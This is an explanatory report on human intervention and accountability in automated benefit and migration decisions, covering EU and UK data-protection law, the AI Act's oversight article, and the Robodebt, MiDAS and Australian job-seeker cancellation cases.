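# Human intervention and accountability in automated decisions on government benefits and migration

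## Who decides when a computer is involved, and what the law requires

Governments handle millions of benefit claims and visa applications every year, and in many large agencies software now does part of the work. It calculates payments, sorts applications into queues and predicts which claimants may be committing fraud. In March 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most UK benefits, had deployed 58 automations, with 38 still active and 20 retired. Together they had handled 44.46 million claims, according to an article that year in the barristers' magazine Counsel. A wrong outcome can deprive someone of rent money, care or liberty. Lawmakers have therefore tried to keep officials involved and answerable, but their rules differ considerably between countries.

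### What the software does

A decision is automated when software produces an outcome for an individual and that outcome takes effect without a person deciding the case. Software can also recommend an outcome, which an official must accept or reject, or select cases for scrutiny. Selection includes triage, which sorts cases into groups for different handling before anyone decides them. It often relies on a risk score, a number that ranks a person by estimated likelihood of error, fraud, flight or danger.

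Lawyers disagree about how much of this counts as automated decision-making. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, uses the term only for systems that effectively replace a human decision, whereas counsel also includes automation that only aids one. The definition matters in practice because claimants can usually appeal against a decision, but may have nothing to appeal against when they are selected for a fraud check, even if their payments stop during the check.

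Developers build these systems in two ways. Some write business rules, which are if-then instructions such as "if monthly income is above the limit, refuse the claim." Anyone with a copy of the rules can work through a case by hand and compare the rules with the statute, but a mistake in a rule recurs in every case the rule applies to. Other developers train a model on thousands of past claims with known results. Training finds which combinations of characteristics went with fraud or error, and the model then estimates the probability of fraud or error in each new claim. Nobody wrote down a reason for that estimate. If investigators used to look harder at one group of claimants, the past claims will contain more detected fraud from that group, and the model will learn the pattern.

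### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose that Ana, an invented claimant who cleans offices part-time, applies for help with her rent.

People have already shaped Ana's case before she fills in the form. Officials and contractors turned the statute into business rules, chose the files used to train the fraud model, and set the score above which a claim goes to an investigator. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment, which rates a system's risks and sets its safeguards, before they use the system. People can also intervene in individual cases. Ana's employer paid her twice in March, once late and once on time, so the payroll data show double her usual income. The caseworker handling her file could telephone her and correct the figure before the software runs. If nobody does, the figure may push her risk score over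 the threshold, and the system would wrongly flag her claim for investigation.

The next opportunity for a person to intervene comes at the decision. The software recommends refusal, and the caseworker can accept that or enter an override, which replaces the output with a different outcome. The usefulness of this step depends on what he can see and what he may change. He may spot the double payment if he can see the payslips, but a red marker on the screen gives him little evidence to check. He may also approve the output without examining the case, which is called rubber-stamping. Even a careful caseworker may show automation bias, a tendency to follow a computer's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

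Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, test a person's role at this stage by asking whether the process can produce an outcome without them. The caseworker is a gate if Ana's refusal goes out only once he signs it, and a switch if it goes out on Friday unless he stops it. The two arrangements can look almost identical on an office screen, but if a busy caseworker does nothing, Ana's claim stays undecided under the first and is refused under the second. Even a gate doesn't guarantee that he thinks about the case, because he can sign as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux also distinguish a person who judges independently from one whose judgment depends on the machine's picture of the case. A caseworker who sees only the software's summary of Ana's income is unlikely to catch a mistake in it.

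After the decision, Ana can ask for internal review, in which the same agency reconsiders, and then go to a tribunal or a court. It is now up to her to notice the error, understand it, meet a deadline and find money for rent in the meantime. The agency may also audit a sample of refusals each month and adjust its rules. Baum and Laux class that as asynchronous correction, which improves later decisions but doesn't change Ana's unless someone reopens her file.

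### Answering for a decision

An agency can answer for a decision when it gives the person affected reasons they can use, keeps a record of what the system did, names an official with the power to change the outcome, and allows inspection by an outside body.

Ana can see the double payment at once if her letter gives her March income, the limit and the source of the figure, but she has nothing to dispute if it says only that she "does not meet the criteria". The record has to show the data used, the version of the rules or model, the output and what the caseworker then did, or nobody can reconstruct the case a year later. The official must have real power over the result, which a helpline worker who can only read out the screen lacks. The person responsible for a machine may also not be the person responsible for a case. As Counsel explains, section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998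 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for operating them, and that person may never have heard of Ana.

Outside bodies examine different aspects of automated decisions. Courts decide whether a decision was lawful. In British benefit cases, Counsel expects challenges over missing or inadequate reasons, discrimination and irrational considerations. Counsel also expects challenges over officials who fettered their discretion (applied a fixed answer where the law required them to weigh the case) or handed their authority to a system without legal power to do so. A court that finds a fault will often send the case back to the agency. Some tribunals can also remake the decision on its facts, which Australian lawyers call merits review. An ombudsman investigates complaints of bad administration, including delay and poor explanation, and usually ends with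 a recommendation. Auditors review the whole programme rather than individual outcomes, including what it cost, how often it erred and whether anyone tested it before launch. A data protection regulator can demand documents and data about the system itself and order an agency to change or stop it.

Carney concludes that preventive rules (such as open hearings before an agency adopts a policy), merits review by tribunals, and the courts have all failed against automated welfare systems internationally. The causes Carney cites include secrecy about the algorithms, complicated redress procedures and a lack of legal aid.

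### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European baseline is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behavior. The article covers both written rules and models trained on data.

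The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained how Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, generally known as SCHUFA. The article applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

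A benefits agency has no contract with Ana, and her consent would hardly be free when she needs the benefit to pay her rent. In practice such an agency needs a statute, and Finland has passed one for its public authorities. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. It lists no such minimum for decisions authorised by statute, but the CJEU held that the statute must contain those rights too, along with duties to use sound statistical methods, keep errors to a minimum, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. A further restriction matters for disability benefits. A solely automated decision may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and again with safeguards.

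Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency whose officials really decide each case falls outside it. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. On that reading, an agency is still covered if its caseworkers merely rubber-stamp the computer's output. However, a claimant will struggle to prove what the caseworker did.

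The SCHUFA judgment closed another loophole in the article. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from the company, and she asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The Hesse regulator rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

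The judges ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank would have to give one but would lack the information. They also held that courts must fully review a regulator's ruling on a complaint, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that courts could check only whether the regulator had handled the complaint properly. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring.

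The reasoning readily applies to a risk score that one public body computes and another acts on. It is less certain how far it applies within a single agency, because the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved. It is also unclear whether being picked for an investigation affects a person "similarly significantly" when a human investigator then decides. Still, under the judgment, evidence that caseworkers follow a score in nearly every case will make it hard for the agency to maintain that the score only informed them.

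In February 2025 the same court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the judges read this as a right to have the company explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complicated formula or a description of every computational step is not enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. Ana, for example, would learn that one ordinary month's wages in March would have got her the benefit. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests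 on both sides.

As of early December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change would make it easier to justify automated decisions under the contract exception. It welcomed the change's removal from an early draft by the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The Council's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), returned to the subject with a recital on whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract when a human could have taken it. The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only after its members agree their own position,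 which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. This dispute matters little to benefit and visa authorities, since they seldom decide under a contract.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new articles generally permit them, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive categories of data, so a disability claim has more protection than Ana's claim for rent.

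The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging that must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This definition is firmer than the word "solely" alone, and it casts doubt on whether rubber-stamping counts as human involvement. But ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government can change the threshold without a new Act. The safeguards also come mostly after the decision, so someone who does not understand the letter, or does not answer it, gets no human review.

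### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine visa and asylum applications. A supplier can argue that a tool is not high-risk because it does only narrow or preparatory work, but that argument fails if the tool profiles people.

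Baum and Laux point out that Article 14 of the AI Act differs structurally from Article 22 of the GDPR. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person's involvement before any decision is issued, whereas Article 14 requires a way to stop the system and a person prepared and able to use it. An agency could meet either requirement and fail the other. A caseworker who signs every refusal but cannot make sense of the score satisfies neither the spirit of Article 22 nor the letter of Article 14. A well-trained supervisor watching a fully automated system may satisfy Article 14 while the agency still needs a statute authorizing the automated decisions under Article 22.

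The AI Act also has a large gap in its coverage of benefits. Its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a calculator built on business rules can wrongly refuse thousands of claims without Article 14 applying. For learned models, the duties were due to start in August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit and migration systems. Until then, claimants in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and their own country's administrative law.

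## Debts and fraud findings issued without a person: Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS

Robodebt and MiDAS both ran on business rules, a kind of software that the EU's AI Act does not cover. Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that compared the earnings benefit recipients had declared with tax records and demanded repayment where the two differed. It began in 2015, and the government abandoned its central method in November 2019. MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, checked unemployment claims for similar mismatches between 2013 and 2015 and issued fraud findings against tens of thousands of people, mostly without an official looking at the case.

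### What caseworkers did before Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits under the name Centrelink. From 2004 it compared what recipients had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. This comparison flagged roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the report of an investigation by the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. A discrepancy did not necessarily mean the recipient had been overpaid, since they might have earned the money before claiming. The department ranked the discrepancies by risk, and caseworkers investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest each year. They asked the recipient for pay records, and if none arrived, they could use the department's legal powers to get them from the employer.

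Caseworkers occasionally averaged a person's income over a period. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they usually did this with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the result would be reliable.

In early 2015 the department proposed to review every discrepancy since 2010–11. It later planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17 alone, nearly forty times the previous number. Caseworkers could not write to payroll offices about that many cases, so the department stopped using its powers to obtain records from employers. Instead, software sent letters to recipients, who entered their past wages on a website, and software calculated the debt.

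From July 2015, staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. The online version started with 1,000 cases in July 2016, and full automation followed in September. The department's use of averaging rose dramatically during the first stage, even though officials still handled the files. The department had stopped making inquiries to employers before the website existed.

### Income averaging, step by step

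Australian benefit law looks at income fortnight by fortnight. The tax record held only a total for each job and the dates of employment, so the department had to turn one figure into many:

1. The software took the total that an employer had reported and divided it by the number of fortnights in the recorded period of employment.
2. It asked the recipient to confirm or correct their income.
3. Wherever the recipient left a gap, it entered the average as that fortnight's income.
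4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any excess payment as a debt.

Ben, a hypothetical fruit packer, has no shifts from July to December and claims benefit for those 13 fortnights. From January to June he earns $2,000 a fortnight, $26,000 in all, and claims nothing. His employer keeps him on the books all year, so the tax record shows a single year-long job. In this simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100 in that fortnight.

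| July to December | Ben's real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Wages per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| "Overpayment" per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| "Debt" over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Ben declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also halves his apparent wages from January to June, but that doesn't help him because he claimed no benefit then. If the employer had recorded January as his starting date, the software would have assessed him correctly. It would still have made errors for anyone whose hours varied within the recorded dates. Glenn noted that averaging sometimes favored the recipient and sometimes overstated the debt.

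Few of the people the scheme examined had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, analysed government data and found that almost nobody with income from work had completely stable earnings, and that many people received benefits for only part of a financial year, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. Whiteford wrote on Austaxpolicy that income averaging suited students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. In 2014, department staff compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% of the averaged debts differed.

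### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that a debt existed, but under the scheme it presumed one from the tax total and the recipient had to disprove it. Ben would have to show that he earned nothing between July and December, but employers don't issue payslips for weeks without work. He would need his payslips from January to June, possibly from an employer that had since closed, or his bank statements. These records could be five years old. The department could have required the employer to hand over its records, but it had stopped doing so.

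Failing to respond also counted against the recipient. As with Baum and Laux's switch, the debt went ahead unless someone stopped it, but here that had to be the person accused of owing it. In the department's 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to its attempts to contact them, a far higher share than assumed in the budget plans.

Glenn found that the first versions of the letter omitted the compliance team's telephone number, and that many complainants had not realised the software would average their income if they didn't enter it for every fortnight. The software also added a 10% recovery fee when someone failed to reply, or replied without reporting a personal difficulty that had affected their declarations. People who never received the letter had no chance to report such a difficulty before the fee was added. The fee would add $585 to Ben's debt.

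In early 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the minister required a manual step by staff before the system calculated a debt from averaged income. The letters to recipients also improved, but the department kept using averaging. It did so in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations each year between 2017–18 and 2019–20, although officials described the method as a last resort. Staff could see when a recipient had supplied no payslips, but the department's instructions still treated the average as good enough.

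### The Ombudsman and the tribunals

Glenn's report, published in April 2017, was the first major outside examination. It made eight recommendations, mostly on letters, help for vulnerable people and the recovery fee. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were correct given the information the department held when it made each decision. But most of the problem lay in the limits of that information, because the department held an annual total and had chosen not to ask employers for more.

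Glenn had also worked with misleading information. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had obtained legal advice that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that officials first withheld this advice from the Ombudsman, then supplied it with contradictory advice from 2017 and a false explanation that the scheme had changed in response to the original concerns. The department's secretary, who did not know of the 2014 advice and had not asked, assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then quoted the Ombudsman's report in their defence.

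The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could remake a decision on its merits, saw the flaw much sooner. On 8 March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it could obtain with its statutory powers. Carney later wrote the article cited above, so he writes about Robodebt partly as a participant.

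A department lawyer found no legal error in the ruling and no grounds for appeal. The department applied the ruling only to that recipient and kept averaging everyone else's income. It lost other cases in the same way. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this first level, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about them, so the next claimant had to win the same argument again. A May 2018 ruling did prompt an appeal, but Social Services dropped it. Internal advice had noted that the appeal would bring the question of legality into public view.

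Few recipients reached a tribunal. In *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), Carney describes debt print-outs full of acronyms, designed for staff entering data, and internal reviewers who had little time to look beyond basic errors, such as whether a person was recorded as part of a couple. Tribunal members could decipher the calculations, but they corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. A right to review does little to correct an error repeated in hundreds of thousands of cases if the agency can treat each case it loses as an exception.

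The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reviewed the scheme again and reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. An earlier draft had a section on legality, which the Ombudsman removed after the secretary of Human Services wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Royal Commission found that statement misleading. Two weeks after the removal, and before the report was published, government lawyers advised the department that a recipient who was suing it had good prospects of success, but nobody told the Ombudsman.

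### The Amato case and the settlements

That recipient, Madeleine Masterton, had applied to the Federal Court in February 2019. Five days later the department recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission concluded that the department's strategy in her case was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on whether averaging was lawful, and in October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The minister did not see the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

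Eight days later Justice Davies made orders in Amato's case that the government had agreed to. Carney explains that the department had no evidence capable of supporting the debt, and that a decision without such evidence is irrational in law. The orders concerned one debt, but the same reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone, a method staff had begun using on a large scale four years earlier.

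Lawyers had filed a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on the day of the minister's announcement. It settled in 2021 for $112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" that should have been obvious to the senior officials in charge. A further settlement in September 2025 provided $475 million in compensation and cost the government $548.5 million in total. According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and the 2025 settlement brought the overall bill to about $2.4 billion.

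The government had budgeted for $4.77 billion in savings from Robodebt. The Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and unwind.

### Why the warnings inside government failed

Australia's royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses and documents to examine what officials had known. It reported in July 2023. Specialists in benefits law had objected before the scheme started. In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the plan needed new legislation. Human Services officials responded by deleting the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from the proposal. The version that went to ministers stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. Holmes found that one senior manager had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that the department's secretary knew the document was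 misleading and stayed silent.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She wrote to the secretary in January 2017, and Holmes found that the secretary failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. In the same month, an acting secretary asked for legal advice on averaging. Holmes found that the permanent secretary had the work stopped because it might expose the scheme's illegality to the Ombudsman. The consultancy PwC almost completed a critical report that year, but the department chose not to receive it. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the invoice but left the advice in draft.

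The reasons Holmes gives mostly concern the conduct of ministers, officials and lawyers rather than technology. Ministers wanted savings and had publicly promised them, and officials feared delivering bad news. In-house lawyers accommodated their departments instead of advising them independently. The two departments kept legal advice from each other. The people who understood the scheme's flaw had no power to stop it, and that decision rested with people who had committed themselves to its results.

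The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, in its *Report* (2023), made two recommendations on automated decisions:

- The government should consider legislation that creates a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. People affected by an automated decision should have a clear path to review. Departmental websites should state that a decision is automated and explain the process in plain language, and agencies should make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine.
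- The government should consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. It would look at the technical side and at fairness, bias and ease of use.

Published rules would have helped, because anyone who compared step 3 above with the fortnightly test in the statute could have seen the conflict. Still, the use of averaging was public knowledge by January 2017, when welfare groups and journalists were attacking it, and the scheme kept averaging for almost three more years. The proposed auditor would have been more likely than any single claimant to connect thousands of similar errors, but the recommendation gives it no power to halt a system.

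The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it promised to consider action on these two recommendations. Work on a new federal framework then began, but the Ombudsman later found that officials had not followed the recommendations when they automated aged care assessments.

Holmes also described the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. This persuasively explains the scale of the harm, since caseworkers could never have sent so many letters, and the distress of people who could find nobody to talk to. It explains less about the unlawful debts, because staff produced those too, by hand in 2015 and again after the manual step returned in 2017. A caseworker could have prevented Ben's debt by phoning his employer or declining to average his income, but the scheme's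 design allowed neither.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance. In October 2013, Michigan's agency introduced the $47 million MiDAS system to replace one that was thirty years old. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole unit that investigated fraud.

MiDAS made a mistake very like Robodebt's by spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the nine weeks for which she had truthfully reported no earnings. Some of the data was also wrong or missing, because the agency had not transferred the old records accurately and newer paper documents never reached the system.

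MiDAS went beyond Robodebt's presumption of debt and presumed dishonesty. When it found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Its searches went back six years, so many claimants had long since found work and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write or telephone to tell them a questionnaire was waiting. If the claimant did not answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Fraud requires intent, but nobody had considered whether the person had lied, made a mistake or reported correctly.

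Benefits stopped at once. The state demanded repayment with interest and penalties of up to 400%. Many people faced demands of $10,000 to $50,000, and a few faced demands of more than $187,000. The agency seized tax refunds and took money from wages. It sent letters that left out the facts behind the finding, often to old addresses, so most claimants learned of the accusation after the 30 days for an appeal had run out. The agency also left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

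Suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year and annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, which looked like success to the agency. One of the administrative judges who heard the surviving appeals wrote that the evidence behind those figures "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter." The Detroit Free Press later reported that agency managers had complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearings system, who then pressured the judges. Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015, after federal pressure, a class action and heavy press coverage.

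### Error rates with and without staff

A 2016 review of more than 22,000 of the computer's fraud findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman attributes this review to the agency. A federal appeals court, which called the system "deeply flawed" in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), attributed it to Michigan's Auditor General, who audits state agencies independently. The figure's reliability depends partly on who did the review, although an agency checking its own work would have had little reason to exaggerate its errors.

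The agency completed a wider review in August 2017. Robert Charette, who covered the affair for IEEE Spectrum, reported the results in January 2018. About 85% of the roughly 40,200 findings that the computer had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. These figures offer a fairer comparison than the often quoted 93% and 44%, which come from two different reviews. In all, the state reversed about 44,000 findings.

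| Findings reviewed | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, 2016 review | over 22,000 | 93% |
| Computer alone, 2017 review | about 40,200 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, 2017 review | about 22,600 | 44% |

The error rate was half as high when a person was involved, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random. If employees mostly handled claimants who had answered the questionnaire, or cases with stronger evidence, fewer of those findings would have been wrong whatever the employees did. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from interviewing the claimant to approving a screen. The true effect of adding a person might be much smaller than 41 percentage points, or larger if staff received the harder cases.

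The 44% is still damning, because an official had some part in each of these accusations. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in public benefits, argue that people who oversee such systems need relevant information, training, and the time and support to analyse and overturn results. Michigan had just dismissed most of its fraud investigators. The remaining staff worked with a system that supplied averaged wages and treated a failure to respond as guilt, and an employee who accepted both would have reached the same conclusion as the computer. The figures give some support to involving a person, and much stronger support to asking what that person has to check before anyone is accused of fraud.

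### Bauserman and the other lawsuits

Claimants' lawyers secured human review through a settlement in *Zynda v. Arwood*, which ended in February 2017. Michigan agreed to stop automated fraud findings and have a person review every allegation. The legislature required human involvement by law the same year. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Lawyers have since returned to court, alleging that the agency broke the *Zynda* agreement and still freezes benefits improperly.

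Refunds did not compensate people for a lost home or a ruined credit record. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action in the state courts, claimants sought damages from the state, arguing that the agency had taken their money without due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair chance to respond. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could sue the state for damages on that ground, a ruling that applies beyond unemployment insurance. The case settled for $20 million in 2024. In a separate case, *Saunders*, the agency agreed to pay $55 million over its practice of collecting alleged debts before claimants' appeals had finished.

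Individuals and contractors paid far less. Four claimants brought the *Cahoo* case in 2017 against state officials and three companies that had worked on MiDAS. The courts dismissed the officials from the case in 2023, and two of the companies settled in 2024, for $120,000 and $60,000.

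## Decisions officials would not reopen: job seekers' payments, a bridging visa and a South African grant

Most people affected by Robodebt and MiDAS got their money back only after years of litigation. An agency can correct a wrong decision much faster by reopening the file. In the two Australian cases below, officials had the information they needed to correct the decisions but left them in place. In the South African case, the rules stopped people from supplying that information.

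### A change in the law that never reached the software

To receive benefits, Australian job seekers must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018 a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties. Contractors known as employment services providers set most of the tasks.

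A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews the person about whether the tasks are realistic and, if it thinks they are, moves the person into the Penalty Zone. There, the person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. The third ends the benefit, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025 the usual payment was between $715 and $837 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at $978.

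Before cancelling a benefit, a caseworker at Services Australia considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the caseworker recorded a failure and the software cancelled the payment at once. This matched the Social Security (Administration) Act until 8 April 2022, under which the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. An amendment on that date changed "must" to "may", so the caseworker also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's notes on the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

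Neither agency changed its procedures or its software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), caseworkers did not consider the new question, and the software gave them no way to, because recording the failure triggered the cancellation. Caseworkers were gates in Baum and Laux's sense, since no benefit ended until they acted. But they decided only whether there was an excuse, which no longer settled the outcome.

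The agencies unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 people in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives the number as 9,642, apparently by joining 964 to the footnote mark 2 that follows it in the report. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), confirms the figure of 964 and counts 985 decisions, since some people lost their benefit more than once. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but about 16% of the people using the employment service.

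The mistake began in the drafting. DEWR's policy staff believed that the amendment would bring the statute into line with what the agencies already did, and they assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers did not consider how the new wording would affect automated cancellations, and assumed that the policy staff understood it. In April 2021, Services Australia staff wrote that it was "critically important" to meet about the removal of "must" and other parts of the bill. After the meeting, DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes, not change them. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again, and the bill went to Parliament a month later. Officials in both agencies had relied on what the department intended, although the caseworker's duty depended on the wording that Parliament enacted.

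### Why the quality checks missed it

DEWR tested the software against the business rules before each release. Nobody had rewritten those rules after the amendment, so the software passed. DEWR's other reviews looked mainly at the content of individual decisions, such as whether a demerit was justified.

Services Australia had a checking system to catch decisions that the legislation did not support. Its staff assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they had no reason to mark one as an error. A separate team investigated cases in which a customer had suffered serious harm, but it looked for poor administration, and these cancellations had followed the procedure exactly.

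The Ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to test a system against the legislation each time they modify it, and to keep monitoring its decisions afterwards. The monitoring was important here because the law had changed while the system stayed the same, so the advice to test after modifications would not have applied.

Parliament had foreseen some of the danger and, in the 2022 Act, required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility. The department drafted one but put it aside after the Robodebt royal commission reported, because it wanted to stay consistent with the government's planned rules on automated decisions. The secretary still had not issued it by August 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that she could have issued it and revised it later.

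### Ten months from warning to pause

In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another subject noticed the problem. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. The secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July without announcing the pause. DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman until late November.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk, but concluded that by March the department knew enough to stop. By carrying on, the department left job seekers to bear the consequences if the cancellations proved unlawful. Pausing risked far less harm than continuing. If the advice had turned out to be wrong, a pause would have spared some people a penalty, whereas continuing took four weeks' income from people who were already below the poverty line.

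The August 2025 report recommended that DEWR not resume these cancellations until its policies, processes and systems complied with the law, and that its secretary issue the overdue framework. It also recommended that both agencies set out who checks automated systems when legislation changes, train decision-makers every year in how to exercise discretion, and continuously test whether the scheme follows the law. They should also plan how to find and remedy errors on a large scale, and correct known errors quickly, telling the Ombudsman in good time. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. A review by the consultancy Deloitte had already concluded that nobody could vouch for the system's decisions.

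DEWR eventually reopened all the cancellations. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit. People who wanted compensation for further losses had to find old records to support a claim. In the second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable, because the agencies had made the error. Robodebt had put a similar burden on recipients.

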